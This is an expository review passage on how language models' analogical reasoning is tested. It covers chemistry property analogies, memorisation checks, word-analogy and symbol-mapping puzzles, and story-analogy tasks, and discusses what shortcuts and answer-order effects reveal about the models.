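Digit matrices and letter strings follow exact rules, so a rule that holds in the source also holds in the target. Chemists often use analogies of the same A:B::C:D form that hold only roughly. For example, they see how much a small change to one molecule alters its boiling point and expect the same change to have a similar effect on another molecule, but sometimes it doesn't. Tests of such reasoning are a little more like real decisions than matrices are, because the solver has to judge how far the relation in the source carries over to the target.

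### An estimate that overshoots

Propane and butane are fuels for camping stoves. A butane molecule has one more carbon atom than a propane molecule, plus two hydrogen atoms that come with it. Two alcohols, 1-propanol and 1-butanol, differ from each other in the same way. So propane is to butane as 1-propanol is to 1-butanol, and someone who knows a property P of the first three can estimate it for the fourth:

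P(D) ≈ P(C) + P(B) − P(A)

Propane boils at −42.1 °C, butane at −0.5 °C and 1-propanol at 97.2 °C. The formula gives 97.2 + (−0.5) − (−42.1) = 138.8 °C for 1-butanol, which boils at 117.7 °C. The estimate is 21 degrees too high because the extra carbon raises the boiling point by 41.6 degrees between propane and butane, but by only 20.5 between the two alcohols. A liquid boils when its molecules have enough energy to escape their neighbours. An extra carbon slightly increases the attraction between molecules, which makes a big difference in propane because its molecules attract each other weakly. It matters less in alcohols, whose molecules already attract each other much more strongly through their oxygen atoms.

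The step from ethanol to 1-propanol is a better source. Ethanol boils at 78.3 °C, and 1-propanol boils 18.9 degrees higher. Adding 18.9 degrees to the boiling point of 1-propanol gives 116.1 °C for 1-butanol, less than two degrees from the true value. Both sources involve the same structural change. Preferring the second is an example of matching, and it takes some chemistry to see why the oxygen matters.

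For other properties, the choice of starting pair makes no difference. Molecular weight is a sum over atoms, so the formula is exact. For 1-butanol, using propane and butane, it gives 60.1 + 58.1 − 44.1 = 74.1.

Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, built a prediction program on the assumption that similar changes in structure bring similar changes in properties. It isn't a language model. To predict a value for a new molecule or material, it picks a known one whose difference from the new one resembles a difference in its training data. It then multiplies a learned function of that difference by a learned function of the known material, so the same change can have a large effect on one material and a small effect on another, which allows for the problem with the alcohols. The program was fairly good at predicting values beyond the range of its training data. For the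 stiffness of solids under pressure in one database, its average error was 47.4 gigapascals, compared with 59.3 for the best of three other methods.

### GPT-5-mini at a hackathon

In September 2025, a team at a hackathon on language models in chemistry tested whether GPT-5-mini could reason in this way. The project, PALS (Property Analogies with LLMs), is one of 88 in *From Knowledge to Action* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from the event.

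The team chose groups of crystals from a public database so that swapping one element for another within a group leaves the bond angles unchanged. One prompt asked for a crystal's properties without giving any data. Another supplied data on similar crystals without instructions on how to use it. A third supplied such data and told the model to form an A:B::C:D analogy. In one response, the model formed Sb₂SnO₆ : Sb₂PbO₆ :: As₂SnO₆ : As₂PbO₆, where lead replaces tin in both pairs.

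Supplying data clearly helped, but instructing the model to use an analogy did not help consistently. The model frequently did not follow the instruction and interpolated instead, estimating the value from those of several similar crystals. Interpolation can be accurate. 1-Pentanol, the next alcohol after 1-butanol, boils at about 138 °C, and averaging its boiling point with that of 1-propanol gives 117.6 °C, almost exactly right for 1-butanol. A solver who averages neighbours can therefore score higher than one who draws the analogy with propane and butane, while doing less analogical reasoning, which is a problem if the test is meant to measure such reasoning.

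The team also asked GPT-5-mini to predict how people had rated the smell of 100 molecules on seven scales, such as "fish" and "pleasant". Each prompt included data on 480 other molecules. Telling the model to use analogies lowered its average error from 11.2 to 10.1 points. The error fell on six scales, most for "ammonia" (13.2 to 10.5), and rose on the seventh, the strength of the smell (11.9 to 12.6).

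However, GPT-5-mini did worse overall than a rule that gives every molecule the average rating. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because anything that makes such a model's guesses less extreme is likely to lower its error, whether or not it has found a good analogy. The team concluded that the ability of language models to perform "true analogical reasoning" remained unclear.

### Hiding the chemistry

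Language models usually receive molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text. Butane is CCCC, 1-propanol is CCCO and 1-butanol is CCCCO (SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms). The analogy about boiling points then resembles a letter-string analogy, in which CCC is to CCCC as CCCO is to CCCCO. A model can therefore easily predict some properties without using any chemistry. For example, each extra C adds about 14 units to the molecular weight, so counting letters gives a close estimate of it.

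In *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, Joe, Song and Chang (2026) tested seven language models on 56 tasks in which they had transformed the values to be predicted. The models predicted raw molecular weight almost perfectly, which the researchers attribute to shortcuts. Under nonlinear transformations, the models got worse, while conventional machine-learning methods were less affected and outperformed them.

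We would expect this drop from a solver that counts letters, but a solver that uses the analogy formula would show it too. If the task were to predict the square of the molecular weight, for example, the formula would give 5,045 for 1-butanol instead of 5,494, because equal changes in structure would no longer produce equal changes in the number. The experiment therefore shows that the models' success was narrow, but not whether they counted letters or used the analogy formula.

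Joe, Song and Chang also found that how abruptly a property changes between similar molecules partly predicts which tasks suit language models. Analogies between molecules are least reliable when the property changes abruptly.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tried to separate what models already knew from what they learned from examples in the prompt. They hid information in six steps:

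| Level | Name given to the property | Values | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its real name, such as "log solubility" | Original | SMILES |
| 2 | Its real name | Reversed in sign and rescaled to 0–100 | SMILES |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | SMILES |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Reversed and rescaled | SMILES |
| 5 | "Sample property" | Original | SMILES with every character replaced |
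| 6 | "Sample property" | Reversed and rescaled | SMILES with every character replaced |

The last two levels resemble the shuffled alphabets of the letter-string tests. They keep the pattern of atoms and bonds but represent it with characters that the model has never seen used this way.

Busch and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. With 1,000 examples in the prompt, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the true solubilities fell only slightly as the researchers removed information, from about 0.96 at level 1 to 0.92 at level 6. For lipophilicity, which is how readily a substance dissolves in an oily solvent rather than water, it fell from about 0.72 to 0.35. The model could evidently learn to predict solubility from the examples alone, but relied much more on what it had learned in training to predict lipophilicity.

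In the solubility test, the model found a pattern in completely unfamiliar material, which resembles the ability that letter-string researchers were looking for. But when everything was hidden, no language model clearly beat the simple statistical method that Busch and colleagues used for comparison, which only counts how often each character occurs in a molecule's string. Their prompt for this experiment also told the models to find the most similar molecules and take a weighted average of their values, which is interpolation and not an A:B::C:D analogy.

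In 19 of 27 combinations of model and property, models did worse with 60 examples than with none, though they usually recovered with 1,000. Busch and colleagues think a few examples conflict with a model's existing beliefs but aren't enough to correct them. The most extreme case was Gemini 2.5 Flash predicting the energy that holds small molecules together. Its correlation rose from about 0.06 to 0.44 when the researchers hid everything, perhaps because it stopped applying mistaken beliefs about this property. But the researchers had also rescaled the values from large negative numbers to a range of 0 to 100, and several other models also did better on this property with the rescaled numbers, so some of the improvement may come from the rescaling.

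Finally, Busch and colleagues checked whether models were reciting published values. They asked for predictions without giving examples and counted how many matched the true value to three significant digits. For the three properties in the main experiment, between 0.16% and 0.33% matched, about the same as for a dataset released after the models' training (0.13%). For 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, 42% matched, and 75% did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If boiling points had been the main test, many correct answers would have come from memory. Hiding the property's name did little to reduce recall, apparently because models could recognise boiling points from the numbers in the examples. Recall fell to about chance only when the researchers also disguised the molecules.

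This reassuring result for the three older datasets does not hold for chemistry benchmarks in general. In a September 2026 follow-up, *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues checked 22 models on 12 benchmarks. On five of them, more than half of the models reproduced published values digit for digit, while on the other seven this happened only in isolated cases.

### Changing the evidence

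Another way to find out how a model reached its answer is to change the information in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. *MolP2SBench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 136 puzzles that run in the opposite direction, from properties to structure. Each puzzle gives the model a molecule with a piece missing, two to four candidates for the complete molecule, and one property of the right candidate, such as its infrared spectrum. The puzzles use 11 kinds of property data, all calculated rather than measured in a laboratory.

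They then replaced the data in two ways. In the shuffled version, the data came from an unrelated puzzle and so did not help identify the original molecule. In the swapped version, the data came from another candidate in the same puzzle, making that candidate the right answer. A model that ignores the data and picks the most plausible-looking molecule would give the same answer in every version.

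The table shows the results for infrared spectra. The score gives equal weight to finding the original molecule and finding the alternatives after a swap. The last column counts only puzzles the model had solved with the original data.

| Model | Score | Loss of accuracy when data are shuffled (percentage points) | Switches to the new right answer after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.1% | 52.2 | 91.2% |
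| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.7% | 49.3 | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.5% | 47.1 | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 82.4% | 39.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 68.6% | 27.9 | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.2% | 15.4 | 46.3% |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.9% | 2.2 | 10.5% |
| Random guessing | 37.9% | | |

The best models clearly use infrared data, but ChemDFM, a specialised chemistry model, hardly does. Scores were lower on other kinds of data. On nuclear magnetic resonance data, which chemists use to work out what surrounds each atom, the three smaller models at the bottom of the table scored close to chance.

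A model can benefit from a piece of evidence on average and still keep its first answer when that evidence changes. Correct hydrogen resonance data, listed atom by atom, raised GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy by 25.2 points over shuffled data, compared with 12.6 points for a plain list of carbon signals. After a swap, however, the model switched to the new right answer less often with the hydrogen data (53.6%) than with the carbon data (67.3%).

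Some of the errors resemble the overshoot in the boiling-point example. Adding a carbonyl group (a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen) usually makes a molecule more polar, meaning that its electric charge is more unevenly spread. Xie and colleagues found 35 pairs of candidates that differed by a carbonyl group, and in 10 of them, the molecule with the group was less polar. GPT-6-Astra chose wrongly in 7 of those 10 cases, compared with 5 of the 25 in which the usual relation held. The other three models tested also made more errors on the exceptions. The exact rates are unreliable with so few cases, but the models seem to have applied the usual relation without working out whether it held for the molecule in question.

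MolP2SBench isn't an analogy test, because the prompt contains no source molecule, but its method would suit one. A researcher could keep 1-propanol as the starting point and change the source pair from propane and butane to ethanol and 1-propanol. A solver that was using the pair should then change its estimate.

### What a correct number leaves open

Tests of molecular properties have an advantage over most other analogy tests because their answers can be checked against measured values, such as 1-butanol's boiling point of 117.7 °C. Letter-string problems can have several defensible answers, and people have to judge the quality of an analogy in prose. The size of an error can also indicate how the solver reached the answer. An estimate of 138.8 °C for 1-butanol suggests that the solver added the full difference between the boiling points of propane and butane to the boiling point of 1-propanol.

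An accurate estimate is less informative, because the model could have remembered the value, counted the carbon atoms, averaged the neighbouring alcohols or compared the right pairs. Blinding makes recall unlikely if the researchers hide enough, but it can't distinguish between the other three methods. Even proof that a model had used an analogy would be weak evidence that it could draw analogies in prose. Segal and colleagues' program, which can't read text, compares pairs of materials by design and often outperforms its competitors.

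These tests also give the model the source of the analogy, or at least a list of candidates. In the scent experiment, the prompt contains 480 molecules, so a model that follows the instruction to draw an analogy has to choose its own pairs, which involves more matching than a puzzle with a single pair. But the published results give only the error of the final prediction, which can be the same for a good pair and a bad one. The PALS team lists ways to evaluate the quality of analogies as future work.

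None of these studies compares models' scores with how well the same models handle analogies in prose, so we can only guess whether a high score on MolP2SBench goes with good judgement about business comparisons.

### A data centre as a model for a battery

Chemists also draw analogies from well outside chemistry, and for these they have to find the source themselves. In *LacMaterial*, Guo (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for such analogies to help design a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that lithium ions travel through. Guo gave the model the analogy between the solar system and the atom as an example and told it to look for "deep relational patterns". The model proposed five sources: a data centre's network, an airport, voltage spikes, a postal system and a grid of city blocks.

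Guo reports that a language model proposed new battery materials by analogy with a data centre. A data centre's network has spare connections, so traffic can take another route if one fails, and an electrolyte might likewise offer lithium several routes in case one gets blocked. The model supported this idea with the example of a battery electrode that contains two forms of carbon, either of which can carry electrons if the other fails. It then replaced some of the lanthanum in a known electrolyte, Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, with neodymium and some of the zirconium with hafnium. This gave Li₇La₂.₅Nd₀.₅Zr₁.₄Hf₀.₆O₁₂, which according to Guo was absent from the databases and literature. With an ordinary prompt, the model mostly adjusted the proportions of familiar recipes, as in Li₆.₉La₃Zr₁.₉Nb₀.₁O₁₂.

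This is much closer to an open-ended analogy task than anything in PALS. The model found the sources itself, although Guo had told it to look for them, and it had to work out what corresponded to what. The mapping seems to fail at an important point. In the electrode, both forms of carbon carry electrons. In the electrolyte, lithium moves through a framework formed by lanthanum, neodymium, zirconium and hafnium. Mixing these metals may make it easier or harder for lithium to get through, but it doesn't obviously create a second route. By the consistency rule of structure-mapping, the two carbons should correspond to two things that carry lithium.

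Checking the idea is also harder than checking a boiling point. Guo used a machine-learning model to estimate the total energy of five candidates, found that all were negative, and took this as a sign of stability. This is a weak test, because unstable compounds can also have negative total energies. Stability depends on whether a different arrangement of the same atoms would have a lower energy. Guo gives no energy estimates for the materials from the ordinary prompt, so the comparison between the two prompts covers novelty and variety but not quality. The analogy was meant to keep lithium moving when a route is blocked, but Guo did not test how well any candidate conducts lithium, citing the amount of computation the simulations require.

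## Tests with word pairs and with words mapped onto symbols

Four-term word analogies, written A:B::C:D, are the simplest tests of analogy in which meaning matters. To complete "planet is to sun as electron is to what?", the solver has to know something about planets and electrons, whereas someone who knows only the digits can solve a digit matrix. Word analogies also allow a shortcut that psychologists call answering by association, in which the solver ignores A and B and picks a word associated with C.

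Alongside the matrices and letter strings, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 four sets of word analogies. These are two of the items, with their options:

- vegetable : cabbage :: insect : ? (beetle or frog)
- love : hate :: rich : ? (poor or wealthy)

Someone who covered up "vegetable : cabbage" would still choose beetle over frog, because a frog isn't an insect. The second item can't be solved without its first pair, because poor and wealthy are both related to rich, and only that pair shows that the answer should be an opposite.

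GPT-3 did at least as well as people on two of the sets. On a third, 374 questions from the SAT (a US college admission test), it beat the estimated average for high-school students. On the fourth, it did slightly worse than a group of 241 undergraduates. Both GPT-3 and the undergraduates did worse on far analogies than on near ones, and GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 3.24 times as high on the near ones.

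We can't tell from these scores how much GPT-3 used the first pair. For items with two options, Webb and colleagues took GPT-3's answer to be the option it gave the higher probability of coming next. Words associated with C tend to be probable after C even without the first pair, so GPT-3 could have gotten some answers right through association alone.

### Chicken and egg

Young children often answer verbal analogies by association. A four-year-old who is told that a horse belongs to a stable and asked what a chicken belongs to may say "egg", while older children and adults usually say "chicken coop". Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, tested whether language models answer as young children do.

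The researchers used Dutch word analogies from an online learning game that 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had played. Each item had five answer options, all associated with the third word of the analogy, so a solver could not eliminate any as unrelated to it. After dropping 17 faulty items, the researchers gave the remaining 855 to eight language models and, in batches of 30, to 120 adults.

They then removed the first pair and asked for the missing word again. Given only "chicken belongs to ?", a solver can't know which relation the question is about. For each model, Johnson and colleagues set aside every item it got right in this form and looked at how well it did on the full versions of the rest. The table shows the results for five of the models.

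| Model | Full analogy | First pair removed | Full analogy, only items missed without the first pair | 12-year-olds on those same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 49% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 53% |

Guessing would give 20%. Johnson and colleagues conclude from the second column of scores that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do. But the adults got 57% right without the first pair, about the same as the best models, and nobody would conclude from this that adults can't use the pair. The result shows that association is enough to solve more than half of the items, not that solvers ignore the first pair when they have it.

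The third column of scores is better evidence. Claude got 80% of the items that it had missed without the first pair, so it must have used information from that pair. Its accuracy on the items it could solve either way works out to about 90%. Association therefore seems to have helped Claude a little, but it can't account for most of the score. It may account for more of the scores of Aya and Command-R, which solved only about half of the harder items.

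The game gives children items that they have a 65% to 85% chance of solving, so few seven-year-olds can have seen the hardest ones, and their scores on these are presumably estimates. For the items left over from the three strongest models, the seven-year-olds' figures are between 10% and 15%, below the 20% expected by chance. Children who answer by association would be expected to score below chance, since the tempting word is often wrong in these items. However, the figures could also be this low because the formula that the game uses to estimate a child's chances makes no allowance for lucky guesses.

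The errors are also evidence against a close resemblance to children. The wrong option a model chose was usually not the one that most children had chosen. GPT-4o and Gemini made errors somewhat like those of adults, though only four adults had solved each item. Like children, most of the models did worse when a wrong option was closer in meaning to C than the right answer was. Claude's accuracy did not detectably depend on this or on how far apart the two pairs were in meaning.

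### Four defensible answers

An ordinary word analogy has one right answer and several wrong ones, whereas the drone maker had to choose between two sources that both fitted to some degree. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, built a word test with the same difficulty. Each of their 1,210 items gives one pair and four others to compare it with, and all four share at least one relation with the first. In one item, the first pair is Washington and the United States, and the options are:

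- Seoul : South Korea
- Moroni : Comoros
- Kingstown : Saint Vincent
- Ottawa : Canada

All four cities are capitals, so the relation "is the capital of" isn't enough to choose between them. Das and Balke scored the answers in three ways. For *relational overlap*, they had GPT-4.1 list the relations within each pair, using sentences from Wikipedia, and rank them by importance. They then multiplied each shared relation's importance in one pair by its importance in the other, added up the products, and picked the option with the highest total. For *context similarity*, they compared sentences that mention both words of a pair. For *prototypicality*, they used word statistics to find the most typical example of the relation among the options. Seoul scored highest on relational overlap and Ottawa on prototypicality. GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa.

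| Model | Agreement with relational overlap | Agreement with context similarity | Agreement with prototypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 41.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 48.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |

Random choice would agree with any of the three keys 25% of the time, so these models hardly followed relational overlap. Listing the important relations of the first pair in the prompt and explaining how to score the options made little difference, raising GPT-4.1's agreement only to 30.9%. Yet on the SAT questions, which each have one right answer, Das and Balke found that GPT-4 did far better than people. They conclude that models go by typical examples and can't yet compare relations in detail.

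A poor relational key would also produce these results, and there are reasons to doubt this one. Ottawa is a good answer on relational grounds because, like Washington and unlike Seoul, it is not its country's largest city. The scoring rule also adds to an option's total for every shared relation, so an option can win because GPT-4.1 happened to list more relations for it. Das and Balke checked the rankings of importance against seven experts and found good agreement (0.79), but only for 12 pairs, all countries and capitals. They compared the models' choices with the three keys but not with people's choices. If people also preferred Ottawa, the key would probably be at fault.

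When asked to justify their choices, models often mentioned that two places were near each other or culturally similar, and left out the relations they had been told to compare. This suggests that they were not following the instructions, but it doesn't show how they chose, since a model can make up an explanation afterwards.

### Completing the analogy without a list

When a problem has no answer options, the solver has to retrieve the last word, D. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, compared the words that people and models come up with. The 26,265 human answers to 846 problems came from a 2020 study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths. Liu and colleagues put each problem to six recent models 40 times. They left out answers that only one person or model had given, and had people rate the rest from 1 to 7 on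 how similar the relation between C and D was to that between A and B.

On average, the raters slightly preferred the models' answers to people's. GPT-5-mini had the largest lead, at 0.18 points. Four other models had smaller but statistically significant leads, and the sixth, Qwen3-32B, was level with people.

The models led because they gave fewer bad answers. People's most common answer to a problem made up 64% of their responses, compared with 85% for the models, and many of the remaining human answers were weak. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. The settings may partly explain why the models gave fewer bad answers. For the four open models, the researchers had excluded the least probable words at each step, which removes some of the odd answers a model would otherwise give.

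Models sometimes found answers that no person gave. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", they answered "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. Of 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. Each item had only eight to ten raters, so some of these will have scored higher by chance.

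To find out what makes an answer good, Liu and colleagues used the parallelogram model, an idea from the 1970s. It treats each word as a point in space and a relation as a step from one point to another. If we take the step that leads from man to woman, and start from king instead, we should arrive near queen:

D ≈ C + (B − A)

This is the formula that gave 138.8 °C for the boiling point of 1-butanol, with word positions in place of temperatures. The positions came from GloVe, a program that places words according to the words that occur near them in a large body of text.

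The models' lead over people was larger on problems where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did. It was also larger where the models used rarer words. The lead was no larger, and if anything smaller, where the models' answers were closer in meaning to C. This is evidence against the idea that the models got better ratings by choosing words associated with C.

Closeness to C nevertheless better predicted which words people and models produced. Of the 2.2 million words in GloVe, the 0.1% closest to C included 84% of people's answers and 89% of the models'. The 0.1% that best fitted the parallelogram included 78% of people's answers and 86% of the models'. But a good answer is usually close to C as well, as queen is to king, so this needn't mean that anyone was taking the shortcut.

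The parallelogram is also only a rough guide to quality. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, and 0.24 after Liu and colleagues adjusted the word positions to fit a large collection of analogies. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

Some of the rest comes from disagreement about what the relation is. A person is both the writer and the subject of a diary. Given "diary is to person as biography is to what?", people tended to answer "author" and models "subject". Both answers are right, for different readings of the first pair. Raters preferred "author", which Liu and colleagues think is because that reading comes to mind first. Such ratings may therefore underrate sound but less obvious analogies, the kind the drone maker needed.

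### From words to strings of symbols

In a word analogy, the solver can lean on having seen the words together. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, made this much harder by asking solvers to carry the meaning of words over into arbitrary symbols. One of their puzzles looks like this:

```
horse    =>  * * * *
cat      =>  * * * *
ant      =>  ! ! ! ! ! !
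bee      =>  ! ! ! ! ! !
chicken  =>  ! !
spider   =>  ! ! ! ! ! ! ! !
dog      =>  * * * *
human    =>  ?
```

The number of symbols is the number of legs. Horses, cats and dogs get asterisks, and the rest get exclamation marks. Every row fits the rule that mammals get asterisks, which makes the answer for a human two asterisks, but every row also fits the rule that four-legged animals get asterisks, which makes it two exclamation marks. Musker and colleagues accept that such puzzles have no single correct solution, and report how often an answer matched the one they had in mind.

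Of all the puzzles, this one is the closest to analogy in prose. Like a letter-string puzzle, it has a pattern to continue and one gap to fill, but the solver first has to decide what matters about each word. People know hundreds of things about dogs, and only two of them are relevant here, just as most details on a page about a drone company would be irrelevant.

Musker and colleagues tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, and seven models released up to 2024. Each solver saw four puzzles of the same type and learned the answer to each before seeing the next. In 62 of the students' sessions, the symbols stood for properties of the things named, as in the animal puzzle. The approximate rates of matching answers were as follows.

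| What the symbols stand for | People | GPT-4 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, such as mammal or not | 70% | 70% | 40–50% |
| Two categories, such as sex and generation in a family | 40% | 70% | 40–50% |
| A number, such as legs | 60% | 20–30% | 40–50% |
| A number and a category | 50% | 20–30% | 20% |

Claude 3 Opus scored between 40% and 70% throughout and never differed significantly from people. GPT-4 did better than people with two categories but badly with numbers. Musker and colleagues attribute the poor results to trouble with counting, since GPT-4 also failed to subtract three asterisks from a row of them when no words were involved. The same weakness came up in the dispute over shuffled alphabets, but here it is easier to distinguish from a failure at analogy because GPT-4 did well on puzzles of the same form that needed no counting.

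The other 132 students worked on puzzles about relations between words. In the basic version, each puzzle has two pairs:

```
square     =>  C C C
rectangle  =>  c c c
circle     =>  C C
oval       =>  ?
```

A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, so the answer is c c. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 405B did not score significantly below people on this version. Weaker models did much worse. An older version of GPT-3 scored about 50%, and the smallest model scored zero. Models with better results on a general benchmark tended to score higher.

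But this puzzle can be solved without the words. Capitals become small letters in the first two rows, so the same change should happen in the next two. When Musker and colleagues removed the words, people and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, Claude 3 about 80% and Llama 405B about 50%. Success on the basic version is therefore weak evidence that a solver used the words' meanings.

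For that reason, they designed another version in which the symbols alone are not enough:

```
pants  =>  H # H
glove  =>  X # X
torso  =>  V
foot   =>  Z
head   =>  M
shirt  =>  V # V
hat    =>  ?
```

The rows for torso and shirt show that a garment takes the symbol of the body part it covers, written twice with # in between. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols could defend four different answers and would be right about 25% of the time. People and Claude 3 were right about 70% of the time. GPT-4 and Llama 405B were right about 35% of the time, although they had matched Claude 3 on the basic version. Claude 3's score is the best evidence from these puzzles that a model can apply a relation between words to unfamiliar material.

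The remaining versions changed how the puzzle was laid out or put misleading words into it, and here even Claude 3 differed from people:

- *Rows in a different order.* With rectangle first and square third, people did as well as before, while all three of the best models did significantly worse.
- *An irrelevant row.* Adding a line such as "pillow => A P" lowered everyone's score by about 25 percentage points.
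- *Unrelated words.* With banana, fireplace, bean and plug in place of the shapes, people's scores fell by about 15 points, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60.
- *An unrelated last word.* With lime in place of oval, people scored about 50 points lower than with no words at all. GPT-4 lost about 80 points and Claude 3 about 50.

The unrelated words are the most revealing of these changes. GPT-4 and Claude 3 could complete the symbols without words, so they could have solved the puzzle with bananas and fireplaces from the symbols alone. Most people evidently saw that the words were useless and ignored them, but the models mostly did not. The result with lime is harder to interpret, because once three shapes have established a pattern, a solver may reasonably think that a fruit requires a different answer.

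The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because only 6 to 18 people took each version and because GPT-4's score was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Small changes in wording raised its score on the symbols-only version from about 20% to about 100%, mostly by making it clearer that the puzzle was unfinished. Musker and colleagues used a prompt that worked well on that version, but GPT-4 might also have done better with the fireplaces under different instructions.

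GPT-4's wrong answers in these puzzles were much like people's. About half combined the given symbols wrongly, and about a fifth copied a row from the puzzle. Claude 3 scored closer to people on the clothing puzzle, but its mistakes were less like theirs. Of its wrong answers, 64% fitted none of the researchers' categories, compared with 23% of people's.

Claude 3 also did worse when it had to reason in words before answering. In one puzzle, square became E K C, rectangle became E % K % C and circle became C K E, so oval should become C % K % E. Claude 3 wrote that the letters came from the names of the shapes and answered O K O. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved the same puzzle. The researchers gave it no other puzzles, so their other results are weak evidence of how such models would do. Given the progress on shuffled alphabets, the best models of 2026 probably have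 less trouble than Claude 3 did.

Even a perfect score would leave much of the drone maker's task untested. The animal puzzle requires searching one's knowledge of animals, but its seven solved rows narrow the search quickly. The chicken, for example, rules out backbones. A manager with one comparison in mind has no solved examples to check her reading against. Being a mammal and having four legs are also attributes, which Gentner's theory says an analogy should discard. The clothing puzzle and most word pairs do involve a relation, but usually only one. A word pair therefore cannot reveal a failure like the razor comparison's, in which one relation matched but the costs connected to it did not.

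## Tests that ask which story is analogous

Unlike most word pairs, a story contains many relations, and whether two stories are analogous depends mostly on which events cause which. Psychologists test whether people notice this causal structure by giving them one story and asking which of two others is the better analogy. The task tests mapping and some matching, but not retrieval.

### One story and two candidates

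The best-known set comes from the 1993 study of recall by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus. In one story, a teacher called Mrs Jackson wants a pay rise. The principal raises his own salary by 20 percent and tells the teachers that there is no money for theirs. She is so angry that she sets fire to his office. Both candidates are about McGhee, a sailor who wants a few days' holiday on land:

- *Story A*: The captain announces that he is going on holiday and that everyone else must stay on the ship. McGhee is so upset that he blows up the captain's cabin.
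- *Story B*: McGhee gets impatient and tries to blow up the captain's cabin. The captain then announces that he is going on holiday and that everyone else must stay to repair the ship.

A solver who only checks which events occur will find a selfish boss and an attack on his property in all three stories. The causes distinguish Story A from Story B. The source contains CAUSE[REFUSE(principal, teacher), BURN(teacher, office)]. If the teacher corresponds to McGhee, the principal to the captain and the office to the cabin, this becomes CAUSE[REFUSE(captain, McGhee), BLOW UP(McGhee, cabin)], which is what happens in Story A. In Story B, the attack comes first and is part of the reason the crew can't leave, so Story A is the better analogy.

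This is a far analogy, since a school has little in common with a ship. Each source has two near candidates as well, which resemble it on the surface but again differ from each other in their causes. For the story of the hawk who gives a hunter her feathers, the near candidates are about an eagle and a sportsman, and the far ones are about two countries and their computers. In both the near and far pairs, the right and wrong candidates have the same characters, so surface similarity should not favour either.

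### GPT-3, GPT-4 and students

Webb and colleagues gave 54 undergraduates 18 of these problems each, half near and half far. The students could also answer that the two candidates were equally good. GPT-3 made 72 choices, covering the near and far versions of all 18 sources with the candidates in both orders. This was the only one of the study's four kinds of test on which students clearly beat GPT-3. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 0.37 times the students' (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.63), and 15 students made no mistakes.

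The significance tests that Webb and colleagues report imply that GPT-3 got 27 of 36 near problems right (75%) and 24 of 36 far ones (67%). Its score on the far problems is not reliably better than guessing between the two stories. Students got about 85% of the far problems right. In a brief test, GPT-4 was almost perfect on near problems and got 75% of the far ones right.

GPT-3 did not always give a good reason for a correct choice. For the far version of the hawk story, it chose correctly and explained that in both stories a protagonist offers something valuable in exchange for a promise of peace. That is also true of the wrong candidate, in which a country sells its neighbour a supercomputer in exchange for such a promise and the neighbour attacks anyway. The explanation therefore gives no grounds for preferring one story to the other, though it may not reflect how GPT-3 chose.

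### Answer order and wording

Lewis and Mitchell noticed that, in Webb and colleagues' data, GPT-4 did better on far problems when the right answer came first. They reran the problems on GPT-4 and on 245 people recruited online.

| Solver | Right answer first | Right answer second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tested by Webb and colleagues | 89% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-4, tested by Lewis and Mitchell | 100% | 72% | 86% |
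| People, tested by Lewis and Mitchell | 78% | 78% | 78% |

GPT-4 scored higher on average than these people, but its choice depended partly on the order of the answers, which has nothing to do with analogy. An average over both orders doesn't show this, and GPT-4 would have scored perfectly on a test that always listed the right answer first.

Lewis and Mitchell also found that a solver might be able to pick the right story by matching sentences, without considering causes. In one source story, a mule called Julius wants to find out if some pears are as rotten as they look, but he can't reach them. In the right candidate, a girl called Cindy wants to find out if some records are as bad as they look, but she can't afford them. The two stories match sentence by sentence. For example, Julius thinks, "These pears seem to be rotten", and Cindy thinks, "These records look really bad". The wrong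 candidate lacks most of these parallels.

When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct candidates to remove the parallels, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. The drop for people is more reliable because it is based on 720 answers to each version. GPT-4's drop was five answers out of 36, which could be due to chance. These results suggest that the parallels helped people and may have helped GPT-4 as much or more.

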